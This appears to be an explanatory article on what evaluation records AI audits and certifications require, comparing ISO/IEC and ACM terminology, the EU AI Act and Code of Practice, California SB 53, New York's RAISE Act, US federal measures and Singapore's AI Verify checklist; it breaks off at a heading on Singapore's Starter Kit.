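# AI audit and certification requirements and the evaluation records they call for

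## What an evaluation record is and how audits and certificates use it

An evaluation record is a set of files that show what someone tested, how, on which version, and with what result. For an AI system, the files usually include the test questions, logs of the system's answers and actions, the scores, and a list of the exact components in use during the test. Companies keep these records for their own engineers, but customers, regulators and outside assessors increasingly want to see them too, because nobody can reliably predict how an AI system will behave from its design.

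Suppose an insurer (the deployer) puts a customer-service assistant on its website, using a language model that another company (the developer) built and hosts. In March the insurer reports that the assistant passed a safety test by refusing to reveal other customers' details in 98 of 100 attempts, against a pass mark of 95. In April the developer updates the model but keeps the product name. In June a customer complains of a leak, and by then nobody at either company can say whether the March test ran on the old model, the new one or a preview of it.

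Milder versions of this have happened. Before releasing GPT-4 in 2023, OpenAI gave outside testers at the Alignment Research Center several early versions of the model, but not the final one. OpenAI acknowledged in its system card (the report a developer publishes alongside a model) that the released version had a longer context length and solved problems better, and that a reliable judgment would need experiments on that version. The passage appears in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, a statement by METR, the nonprofit that grew out of that testing team. METR later evaluated GPT-5, a name that covered more than one model. Replying to a comment on that evaluation, Sato, of METR's staff, confirmed that the tested model was gpt-5-thinking and agreed that it would be good to specify this. The reply settled which model was tested because someone still knew, but the insurer has nobody to ask.

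To settle the insurer's case, an auditor would need:

- the exact model version that answered in March, and the date of every update since;
- the rest of the system under test, meaning the instructions, tools, filters and data sources around the model as they stood during the test;
- the test cases and the pass mark, with some evidence that the insurer fixed the pass mark before it saw the results;
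- the transcripts, which are the full logs of each test case, including failures and any runs the insurer threw away;
- the scoring rules, and the name of the person or the judge model (a language model that scores another system's answers) that applied them;
- the names of whoever ran the test and whoever checked it, with dates.

If an evaluation record omits the model version, the other items in the record cannot fully replace it. Comparing the dates of the transcripts with the developer's release dates might narrow down which version was tested.

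Not every organization mentioned in discussions of AI auditing issues certificates or has the power to demand records. METR describes its output as measurement research and applied assessments, and it does not certify AI systems. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) publishes detailed testing advice, but following it is optional. Its *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) is, in its opening words, "a set of voluntary guidelines".

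### Evaluation, audit, certification and accreditation

Evaluation is the broadest of these words. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has proposed a definition in its *Outline* (2025), a plan for a draft that it hopes will become an international standard. Under this definition, to evaluate something is to use a documented method to determine whether, or how far, it meets a documented set of criteria. Testing is one such method, in which the evaluator follows a strict, repeatable procedure to measure particular characteristics. For example, counting how many questions from a fixed set an AI assistant answers correctly is a test, while interviewing its users is not, though it can be part of an evaluation.

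The other terms come from a vocabulary that two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, maintain for every industry. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) defines conformity assessment as the "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled", though an assessment can also show that they are not. The object of the assessment can be a product, a process, a service, an organisation, a person or a claim, but there must always be a stated requirement. An evaluation result, such as a score of 98 out of 100, becomes evidence of conformity only once somebody has specified what score is good enough, and for what.

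To audit something is to gather information about it and judge objectively how far it meets requirements that were set before the audit began. The auditor does not have to run any tests. In the insurer's case, the auditor might only read the files from March, ask for the missing ones, and compare their contents with the insurer's claims, so the quality of the evaluation record limits the quality of the audit.

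Certification is a formal statement that an object meets the requirements, made by a body that is independent of the provider and has no interest in the object as a user. If the insurer makes the same statement about its own assistant, ISO/IEC call it a declaration. Hiring outsiders does not by itself make the declaration a certification, because the ISO/IEC vocabulary classes work by a consultant who acts for the insurer and under its control as first-party, like work by the insurer's own staff. A reader who sees the phrase "externally tested" therefore needs to know who controlled the tester. A certificate does not by itself give the buyer a contractual or legal guarantee.

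Accreditation applies one level up, to the bodies that test or certify. It is a formal statement that such a body is competent, impartial and consistent in specific activities. A laboratory's accreditation is not evidence about any assistant it will test.

An accreditation body examines a testing firm and accredits it to run safety tests on chat assistants. The insurer hires the firm, which tests the assistant and writes a report. A certification body then reviews whether the testing was suitable and adequate, compares the reported results with the requirements in its own rules, and decides whether to issue a certificate. The certification body may never interact with the assistant itself. It relies on the report for the firm's findings, and the accreditation gives it a reason to trust the firm's work.

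On 18 May 2026, Singapore's minister for digital development, Josephine Teo, announced an AI Tester Accreditation Programme, which AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026) describes as the first of its kind in Asia. Under the criteria in AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation*, assessors use guidelines such as IMDA's Starter Kit to check a firm's good standing and its technical competence in the testing services it claims to offer. Accreditation recognises the firm's testing service but does not certify its clients' systems.

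Testing laboratories and product certifiers are also held to different standards, ISO/IEC 17025 for laboratories and ISO/IEC 17065 for certifiers. ANSI's *ISO/IEC 17000:2020 Conformity Assessment Vocabulary Released* lists laboratory accreditation and product-certification accreditation as separate programmes of the accreditation body ANAB. Laboratory accreditation does not show that a firm is fit to issue product certificates.

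This arrangement most easily goes wrong in the test report. NATA's *General Accreditation Guidance* (2018), a clause-by-clause summary of ISO/IEC 17025 by Australia's accreditation body, lists what a report must normally include. Among the requirements are an unambiguous identification of the item, the method and any deviations from it, the dates of the work, and a statement that the results relate only to the item tested. If the laboratory tested the March version of the assistant and the certifier then issues a certificate for "the assistant", the certificate also covers versions the laboratory did not test. ISO and IEC call what a certificate covers the "scope of attestation", and it is the first thing to read on a certificate.

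A laboratory is responsible for everything in its report except information the customer supplied. It must clearly mark that information and add a disclaimer where it could affect the validity of the results, according to the assessor's checklist that PJLA, another accreditation body, uses for the same standard. The laboratory cannot inspect a hosted model to confirm its version, so it relies on the insurer, which relies on the developer. An accurate report would therefore mark the model version, the most important line in the record, as customer-supplied information.

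Certificates also differ in what they cover. Some cover a management system, which is the set of policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to run some part of its work. ISO/IEC 42001 is the standard for AI management systems. A certificate against it supports the claim that the insurer has a working way to, for example, assign responsibility for its AI systems and review their risks. It does not support the claim that the assistant keeps customers' details private, which would require a product certificate with requirements about the assistant's behaviour and a scope that identifies the assistant. The two are easy to confuse on a company's website, where both may appear as a logo. The insurer could replace the model every month and still run the same management system, but each replacement would raise doubts about the product certificate.

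### Three meanings of "reproducible"

An auditor who distrusts a result can ask someone to try to obtain it again. People use "reproducible" to describe three different situations. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society that awards badges to research papers whose results hold up when checked, gives each a separate term in *Artifact Review and Badging*. *Repeatability* means that researchers can reliably repeat their own result. *Reproducibility* means that an independent group can obtain the result with the original team's materials, such as its software, scripts and input data. *Replicability* means that an independent group can obtain the result with materials it developed entirely on its own.

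In the insurer's case, repeatability is the least demanding standard. The same engineers run the same 100 attempts again and get about the same score. That rules out a fluke, but the engineers may be relying on a setting that they all know about and nobody wrote down. Giving the files to another team exposes such gaps, because the new team has only the record to work from. The new team will still repeat any mistakes in the record. If the 100 attempts are all crude requests that any model would refuse, it will get the same misleadingly good score.

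Replication tests the conclusion itself. If another team writes its own attempts to extract customer data, scores them by its own rules and also finds that the assistant nearly always refuses, there is much stronger reason to believe that the assistant is safe in this respect. A failure to replicate is harder to interpret. The system may have changed, the original test may have been too easy, or the two teams may have measured different things under the same name. Without a good record of the original test, it is very hard to tell which of these happened.

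ACM swapped its definitions of "replicated" and "reproduced" in 2020, which can mislead anyone reading older work. Before then, "replicated" meant that another team had obtained the results with the original authors' materials, and "reproduced" meant that it had used independent materials. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) explains that the swap was made to match usage in other sciences, after discussions with the US information-standards body NISO. Badges issued up to 14 May 2020 keep the old meanings. Stating who repeated a test and with whose materials is safer than relying on either term.

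The useful target for an evaluation record is reproducibility as ACM currently defines it, which means another team can repeat the test from the record and get a result within a stated tolerance. ACM's definition already calls for the second team to obtain the measurement "with stated precision" over multiple trials, so allowing a tolerance does not loosen the standard for AI.

### The laboratory rule, and why AI systems strain it

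Testing laboratories have long worked under a rule of this kind. Clause 7.5 of ISO/IEC 17025 requires the technical records of each laboratory activity to hold enough information for someone to repeat it under conditions as close as possible to the original. Where possible, the records must also help identify what affected the result and its uncertainty. Staff record original observations as they make them, and the records name the people who did the work and those who checked it. If a record is amended, the laboratory keeps both versions and notes the date, what changed and who was responsible. The rule is older than the language models to which people now apply it, since NATA classes the main part of the clause as only a rewording of the 2005 edition.

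A laboratory must follow ISO/IEC 17025 if it seeks accreditation under the standard, or if a contract or regulator requires it. An AI company testing its own product has no general duty to follow it. The standard's record-keeping rule is still a good one to judge such a company by, partly because it requires little. The records must allow someone to repeat the work, but the second result need not match the first.

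Even this modest rule assumes that the tested item will still be available. A laboratory that tests steel can store the bar, or a piece cut from the same batch, and NATA lists retesting retained items as one of the checks on validity. A tester can't store a hosted model, and the developer can alter or retire it, possibly without notifying testers who reach it over the internet. If the developer publishes the model's files, the tester can keep a copy and then only needs to preserve the rest of the test setup.

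Outputs also vary between runs. The same version of the insurer's assistant, given the same 100 attempts, might refuse 98 on Monday and 96 on Tuesday. NIST warns that evaluations of AI systems will often show tendencies or likelihoods rather than definite measures, and that anyone receiving the results needs to understand this.

Tests of AI agents are even harder to repeat. An agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as browsing websites, sending messages or editing files. The conditions of a test include whatever the agent acts on. An agent that books flights encounters different prices and web pages on its second run, and perhaps a booking left over from its first. NIST notes that many AI systems are hard to test because the relevant factors are difficult to specify or hold constant. It also treats evaluation results in general as time-bound, and considers this limitation particularly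 pronounced for AI.

According to NIST, the developer understands the model but is unlikely to know how resellers and customers will use it, while the end user knows the setting but lacks the technical insight. Neither could write the whole record alone. The insurer can save its own instructions and filters, but it needs the developer to say what changed in April.

In a non-binding outline, NIST proposes fuller documentation than other fields might need. Evaluators would explain what they could and could not measure, how uncertain and how general the results are, why they made their choices, and how far the results are likely to hold as time passes and conditions change.

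ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a technical specification for testing AI systems, explains how testers can use the documentation templates from an established series of software-testing standards, and adds AI-specific tests of data quality and of models. Reusing the templates seems sensible, since most of the information an auditor would want from the insurer is the same as for any software. The model version is an exception, because even if a template has a field for it, the insurer can fill it in only if the developer discloses which version it is serving.

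## Finding out which laws and codes require records

Whether the insurer can make the developer disclose the model version depends partly on the law. A law can impose four separate duties on an AI company:

- to test a system;
- to keep records of the tests;
- to publish something about the tests;
- to let an outsider examine the system or its records.

Legislators often impose one of these duties without the others. One developer may have to publish a summary of its safety tests but be free to delete the transcripts behind it. Another may have to keep its test reports for ten years but only have to show them to a regulator. A law described as requiring "testing" or "transparency" therefore may not require the developer to keep records that an auditor could check.

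The main AI laws in the EU and the US cover either systems used for sensitive purposes or the developers of large models. They mostly don't apply to the insurer's customer-service assistant, though they may apply to the model it runs on.

### High-risk systems in the European Union

The EU's AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, has the most detailed rules on test records, and the strictest of them apply to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because its use is on a list that includes hiring, credit scoring and marking exams. The list also covers systems that assess risk or set prices for individual customers of life or health insurance, but not chatbots that answer questions about insurance policies.

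None of the high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July and postponed them. Leaseurope, a leasing-industry federation, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products. The regulation's recitals attribute the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up assessment arrangements in member states. Under the transitional rules, reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, a system already on the market is generally exempt from the high-risk duties unless its design later changes significantly.

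The delay gives companies less extra time than it seems to, because they can't honestly create test records after the fact. For example, a company that launches a pricing system in mid-December 2027 will need records of tests it ran before the launch.

Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the changes in the Act's text. Most record duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system, or has one developed, and releases it under its own name. Article 9 requires the provider to test a high-risk system before release, against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" it has already defined. An insurer that set its pass mark at 95 after seeing its system score 98 would break this rule.

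Article 11 then requires technical documentation, and Annex IV lists the contents. They include:

- the version of the system and how it relates to earlier versions;
- the testing procedures, the test data and the metrics;
- test logs, and test reports that the responsible people have dated and signed.

This is close to what an auditor would need in the insurer's case. The annex does not define "test logs", so it is unclear whether a provider must keep the full transcript of every test case or only the scores. Keeping the transcripts is safer, since no one can check a score without the answer that was scored.

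Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically while people use them, so that the provider and the authorities can trace problems and monitor the system after release. These logs can't replace test records, because they show what the system did in real use rather than under chosen conditions.

Article 18 of the Act requires the provider to keep the technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. Providers and deployers need to keep the automatic logs under their control for only six months, unless the system's purpose or another law calls for longer. If a customer disputes an insurance price nine months after receiving it, the insurer should still have the test reports for the pricing system but may lawfully have deleted the log of that decision. However, insurers and other financial firms keep these logs as part of the files that financial-services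 law already requires, so a longer period may apply to them.

The technical documentation is not public. National authorities can demand it, along with access to the automatic logs and the test data, and they can obtain source code under tighter conditions. The provider must give deployers instructions for use that state the level of accuracy for which it tested the system, but it does not have to give them the test reports.

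For most of the listed uses, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, and no outsider checks the file before release. The Act calls this procedure internal control. The provider then signs a declaration, which in ISO/IEC vocabulary is a first-party declaration and not a certification. Biometric systems are the main exception. Their providers must go to a notified body, an assessment organisation designated by a national authority, unless they have fully applied the official standards. Systems embedded in products follow the assessment procedure for the product, which often involves a notified body too.

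When a notified body is involved, it can have full access to the training and test data and demand more evidence, and it must run its own tests if it finds the provider's tests unsatisfactory. Its certificates last at most four years for the listed uses and five years for products, although a substantial modification can require a new assessment sooner.

A provider that breaches its duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Giving authorities or notified bodies false, incomplete or misleading information carries a maximum fine of €7.5 million or 1% of turnover. For small companies, each maximum is the fixed sum or the percentage, whichever is lower.

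These duties will also apply to fewer systems under the Omnibus, which narrows the definition of a safety component to systems intended to prevent or mitigate risks to health or safety. According to the recitals, systems intended solely for user assistance, convenience or better performance do not count, even inside a regulated product. The Commission may also limit particular AI Act requirements where the law for a product already gives equivalent protection, so a manufacturer needs to check that law as well as the AI Act before deciding which records to keep.

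A ban in the Omnibus gives companies a new reason to keep records, though it doesn't require them to. It prohibits AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers systems intended for this purpose, as well as systems that lack reasonable safeguards and for which such output is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome". The recitals treat safeguards as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. The provider of an image generator would probably need dated tests of a known version to demonstrate this.

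### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which other companies build into their products. The insurer's assistant almost certainly runs on one. The rules have applied to new models since August 2025, and providers of models released before then have until August 2027 to comply. The law firm Steptoe notes that the Omnibus did not suspend or defer these rules. The Commission has been able to fine providers of these models since August 2026. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists a larger enforcement role for the Commission's AI Office among the Omnibus's main changes.

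Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation of the model's training, testing and evaluation results, and to hand it over if the AI Office or a national authority asks. Providers of open-source models are exempt unless the model poses systemic risk. The article mainly imposes a duty to keep records, since it does not require providers of ordinary general-purpose models to run any particular test.

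The provider must also give information to companies that build the model into their systems, and this is the duty that could help the insurer. The information must be up to date and include the model's release date and the versions of relevant software, but the list does not include a running log of changes to a hosted model or a separate identifier for each update. The insurer could cite Article 53 when it asks what changed in April, but a contract that requires the developer to announce changes would serve it better.

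Providers of models with systemic risk have heavier duties. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Article 55 requires providers of these models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, to conduct and document adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model behave badly), and to reduce the risks they find.

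The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice explains what a good evaluation record for such a model contains, which the Act doesn't do in any detail. Independent experts drafted the Code, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. Providers that sign can use the Code to show that they meet their duties under the Act, and others must show this in some other way. In 2025 Meta declined to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

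Under that chapter, a signatory writes a Safety and Security Model Report for each systemic-risk model and gives it to the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market. The AI Office can accept a delay of up to 15 business days if the company is acting in good faith and supplies an interim report. The Model Report gives the evaluation results and describes how the company ran and scored each evaluation, how it tried to draw out the model's full abilities, and how results compare between versions of the model.

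The signatory also supplies at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples are enough to show a reader what a test looked like, but far too few to check its score. Suppose a judge model wrongly scored 5 answers out of 100. The chance that five randomly chosen answers would include none of the errors is

(95/100) × (94/99) × (93/98) × (92/97) × (91/96) ≈ 0.77.

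So a reader would miss the problem about three times in four. The AI Office can ask for more samples, but the company can provide them only if it still has them.

The chapter sets a standard of rigour for evaluations that includes reproducibility. It also commits signatories to keep a detailed description of their evaluations and results for at least ten years after the model goes on the market. A description contains less than full transcripts, so a company could plausibly meet this commitment without keeping enough detail for another team to repeat the test.

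Signatories also agree to have qualified independent evaluators test the model, in addition to their own staff. A company can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process, or if it searched early and found no qualified evaluator. The Model Report must then justify the lack of outside evaluation. The second exception shows that the drafters expected qualified evaluators to be scarce.

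The public sees much less than the AI Office does. Signatories publish summaries of their Model Reports when this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can remove sensitive material first. The insurer would probably see only the summary.

The Code sets no fines, but the Commission can fine a provider that breaches the Act's duties for general-purpose models up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The same limit applies if the provider refuses a request for documents or blocks an evaluation. The Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, for example when the documents it has received are not enough. Providers that have not signed the Code may also have to give these experts access.

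### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025. He had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, the year before (Goodwin, 2025). SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026.

The chaptered text, which GovBuddy reproduces, covers frontier developers, defined as those that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. This threshold is ten times the one at which the EU presumes systemic risk, so a model can fall under the EU's rules but not California's. The heaviest duties apply only to large frontier developers, which had revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

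A large frontier developer must publish a framework that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. When the developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarizes its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results and explains how far outside evaluators were involved. The developer also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from its internal use of its models.

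All of these documents are summaries or descriptions. SB 53 does not require a developer to keep test transcripts, identify every component of the system under test, or record a test in enough detail for someone to repeat it. The framework must describe how the developer uses third parties to assess risks, but the law does not require an outside audit or set a minimum amount of outside testing.

The only retention period for this material is in the rules on redaction. A developer may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from what it publishes if it describes and justifies the removal as far as it safely can. It must then keep the unredacted information for five years. This requirement doesn't cover information the developer never recorded, such as the model version.

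A large developer can still create stronger duties for itself through the framework it publishes. California's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, including when a developer fails to follow its own framework. If a developer promises in its framework to store the transcripts of every dangerous-capability test, deleting them could be a violation. Because these voluntary promises become enforceable, cautious lawyers may keep them vague.

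SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If the attorney general challenged a published test result, a good evaluation record would be the developer's best defence.

### New York's RAISE Act and the lost replication clause

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally had a much stronger record-keeping requirement. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required large developers to record the specific tests and results they used to assess a frontier model, in "sufficient detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure". Developers would have had to keep these records for as long as the model was deployed, plus five years. Such records would have supported what ACM currently calls reproducibility.

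Governor Kathy Hochul signed this text on 19 December 2025, but only after lawmakers had agreed to amend it to bring it closer to California's law. According to the approval memo quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), the agreement also lets a developer describe the limits of its knowledge when it reports an incident with a model that someone else has modified.

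Hochul signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It probably drops the replication clause. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the amendment as a substantial overhaul that closely tracks California's law in many respects, and California's law has no such clause. This is an inference, since Cooley also notes a few important differences between the two laws. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the core transparency requirements as largely intact, but keeping detailed test records is a separate duty from transparency. Developers should check the signed amendment for the clause, because summaries from December 2025, such as the one on JD Supra, describe the earlier text.

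The final RAISE Act applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The definition of a large frontier developer now depends on revenue instead of computing power. Davis Polk lists the main duties as filing disclosures, publishing detailed risk-management documents and reporting safety incidents, with most of the burden on large developers.

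MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* confirms that the final law has no third-party audit requirement, although earlier drafts had one. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

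If the replication clause has been removed, neither state requires developers to keep records detailed enough for an outsider to repeat a safety test. New York came close to requiring this, and its 2025 wording is still good to use in a contract.

### The federal framework and the dispute over licensing

The United States has no general federal law on testing frontier models. On 2 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed an executive order that directed agencies to create a classified process for measuring models' abilities in cyberattack and defence, and a voluntary framework for cooperation with developers before they release their most capable models.

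According to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may ask whether its model qualifies, and may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The government can share its assessments with developers and researchers where it considers this appropriate.

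Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes a clause in the order stating that nothing in the relevant section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" requirement. Formally, then, a developer can decline to take part and still release its model.

That freedom looked doubtful later in June, when the government used export controls against Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Fortune (2026) reported that this effectively took them off the market. The government then worked with the company to strengthen security before the models became available again. In October, Adam Conner called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system in the title of his article for the legal publication Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

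Both descriptions are partly right. The framework requires no licence, and a company that ignores it breaks no published rule. But the government has shown that it can halt a release by other means, so developers may not feel free to refuse. One forced withdrawal is limited evidence of a regular practice, since the government might use the power only rarely, but it is enough to change how a cautious company plans a release. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advised developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for the 30 days.

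The secrecy matters more than the label to anyone who wants to check a test. The benchmarks are classified, and in August the administration declined to publish the framework after reviewing it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and other companies. Fortune reported that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called that decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, and Conner listed which models it covers and who has access to it among the open questions. An outside auditor can't judge whether a model met requirements the auditor isn't allowed to read. If the insurer's developer said that its model had "passed federal review", the insurer could not find out what the review required.

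A separate agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, comes closer to an audit commitment. Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models during training and deployment, and have an internal team check that the monitoring works, an independent external auditor or evaluator assess the controls, and an independent board committee oversee all of this.

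The accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. A company that follows it faithfully might still produce an audit of its controls without a repeatable record of any particular model test.

### Amodei's proposal and Sacks's reply

In June 2026 Anthropic published a policy framework that called on Congress to go further and require independent safety testing. According to Quartz (2026), the requirement would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations if the developer also earned more than $500 million from AI or spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development. The tests would cover biological weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, loss of control over AI systems, and AI that speeds up AI development. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* adds that governments and industry should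 set standards for independent evaluators and make sure they have funding and enough access to models.

In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, extended these ideas in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlined legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded inside companies, speed limits on AI systems that improve AI, and a managed pace for the whole field. According to *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026), the audits would be independent, a new model could not help build its successor for 60 to 90 days, and the government could block training or releases. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had already begun working with embedded evaluators voluntarily.

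This is a proposal, so developers have no duties under it. VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that David Sacks, a White House adviser, dismissed it as "regulatory capture", which means that an industry shapes regulation to serve its own interests, for instance by supporting rules that large companies can afford but new competitors can't. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, also reported that Amodei's proposals were received coldly outside Anthropic.

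The objection has some force. Anthropic already does much of what it wants Congress to require, so the rules would cost it less than they would cost a rival starting from nothing. The thresholds in the June framework partly answer the objection, because they would exempt companies with low AI revenue and modest research budgets. But they would not exempt a well-funded newcomer or stop the largest companies from influencing which tests count. Requiring published test criteria and evaluators whom the developers do not choose would reduce that influence. Sacks's charge about who benefits from the rules does not address whether independent testing would find dangers that companies miss.

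### The instruments compared

The table shows the position in December 2026. "Large" refers to each state's revenue-based definition.

| Instrument and status | Who is covered | Test records | Who may see them | Retention | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems: binding, but applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Mainly providers; deployers must keep logs | Test procedures, data, metrics, logs and signed reports; automatic logs of use | Authorities; notified bodies where involved | 10 years for documentation; at least 6 months for logs of use | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
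| EU AI Act, general-purpose models: in application | Model providers, with an open-source exemption | Testing process and evaluation results; adversarial testing for systemic-risk models | AI Office and national authorities; limited information for companies that build on the model | No general period in Article 53 | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| EU Code of Practice, Safety and Security chapter: voluntary | Signatories with systemic-risk models | Model Report, sample outputs, description of evaluations, outside evaluators' reports | AI Office; summaries for the public where necessary | At least 10 years | None of its own |
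| California SB 53: in force | Frontier developers, with most duties on large ones | Summaries of risk assessments and results; no duty to keep transcripts | The public; state emergency office for internal-use summaries | 5 years for redacted information | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act: applies from 1 January 2027 | Frontier developers, with most duties on large ones | Published risk documents; the 2025 replication clause has probably gone | The public and the state | The 2025 text set deployment plus 5 years for test records; check the signed amendment | $1 million, then $3 million |
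| US federal framework: voluntary and unpublished | Developers of "covered frontier models" that take part | Classified government assessments of cyber abilities | Government; developers and researchers where appropriate | Not public | None in the order; export controls are a separate power |
| White House accord: voluntary | Six signatory companies | Internal and external assessments of safety controls | Board committee | None reported | None |
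| Amodei proposal: not law | Frontier developers | Risk assessments, independent tests and audits | For Congress to decide | For Congress to decide | Government could block training or release |

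## Following Singapore's guidance on testing and agents

The EU and US laws mostly don't cover the insurer's assistant, and the rules for the model beneath it include little guidance on testing a finished product. Singapore has published much more, through IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation, which IMDA set up in 2023 to develop open-source testing tools. The material includes a checklist for organisations, a manual for testing applications, a framework for deploying AI agents and a scheme for accrediting testing firms. An insurer in any country can use the first three and faces no penalty for ignoring them.

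IMDA does not demand versioned, reproducible records in these documents. Each document has a passage that comes close to such a demand, but the passages differ a good deal in what a company would have to keep.

### AI Verify: a checklist for the organisation

A company fills in AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* for a particular AI system, but most of the questions are about how the company works, including which policies it has, who reviews the system and what staff write down. The checklist covers 11 principles: transparency, explainability, reproducibility, safety, security, robustness, fairness, data governance, accountability, human oversight, and the wellbeing of society and the environment. IMDA and Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission launched it in 2022 for older kinds of AI, and a 2025 update extended it to generative AI.

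AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* divides each principle into outcomes, processes meant to achieve them, and evidence that the company has carried out those processes. The web version has 106 checks, 10 of them on reproducibility. Under one safety check, the company chooses benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions) that suit its use of AI and writes down its instructions to red-teamers, who deliberately try to make the system misbehave. The responsible staff decide whether the scores are acceptable. The evidence for this check is documented results from a testing tool. For most other checks, the Foundation accepts internal documents, such as a policy, a log or a procedure manual, or correspondence with users and suppliers.

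The company answers each check with Yes, No or Not Applicable. According to AI Verify Foundation's *Complete Process Checklist*, which explains an older version of the toolkit, Yes means that the company has implemented the criterion and has documentary evidence. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Primer* (2023) allows a company to assess itself and states that there is "no pass or fail". The insurer could therefore answer Yes to 106 checks and send the summary report to a client without anyone outside the company having reviewed the evidence.

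The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Sample Report* reserves the name "AI Verify Report" for unmodified reports generated by the toolkit. This discourages companies from editing awkward answers afterwards, but it doesn't prevent them from entering wrong answers in the first place. The checklist is still useful to an auditor who asks for the document supporting each "Yes".

The reproducibility principle comes closest to describing an evaluation record. AI Verify Foundation defines it to include whether the system performs consistently and whether an independent party can get the same results from similar inputs. ACM would call the first part repeatability and the second reproducibility. To check it, the company runs the model several times on the same input and sees whether the outputs stay within limits that the system's owner accepts. This is looser than the definition, which, taken literally,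 would rule out most chat assistants because they word their answers differently each time.

Under several other checks, the company should track the code, training settings and source data for each version of a model. These checks suit a company that trains its own models. The insurer rents its model and has none of this information, so it could only ask the developer or answer Not Applicable. It could complete a different check, meant for users of third-party models, by assembling its own test set and comparing the results with the developer's accuracy claims.

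Check 3.11.1 comes closest to describing a versioned test record. It calls for an audit trail of when and how the company deployed each model, including the testing data and "what version of the model artefact was used". With such a trail, and some help from the developer, the insurer would have known in June which model its customers were using in March. But the trail tracks deployments and does not link test scores to versions. The check's examples of acceptable evidence also omit the testing data. Another check calls for the company to log every input and output and store them for "a reasonable duration", without giving a specific period.

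The security checks add backups of the test cases, with a note of who changed what, and periodic verification of hashes, short fingerprints that reveal whether a file has changed. A company that did all of this would have most of the parts of an evaluation record, but they would be in different places, and somebody would still have to assemble them for each test.

### The Starter Kit: testing the application

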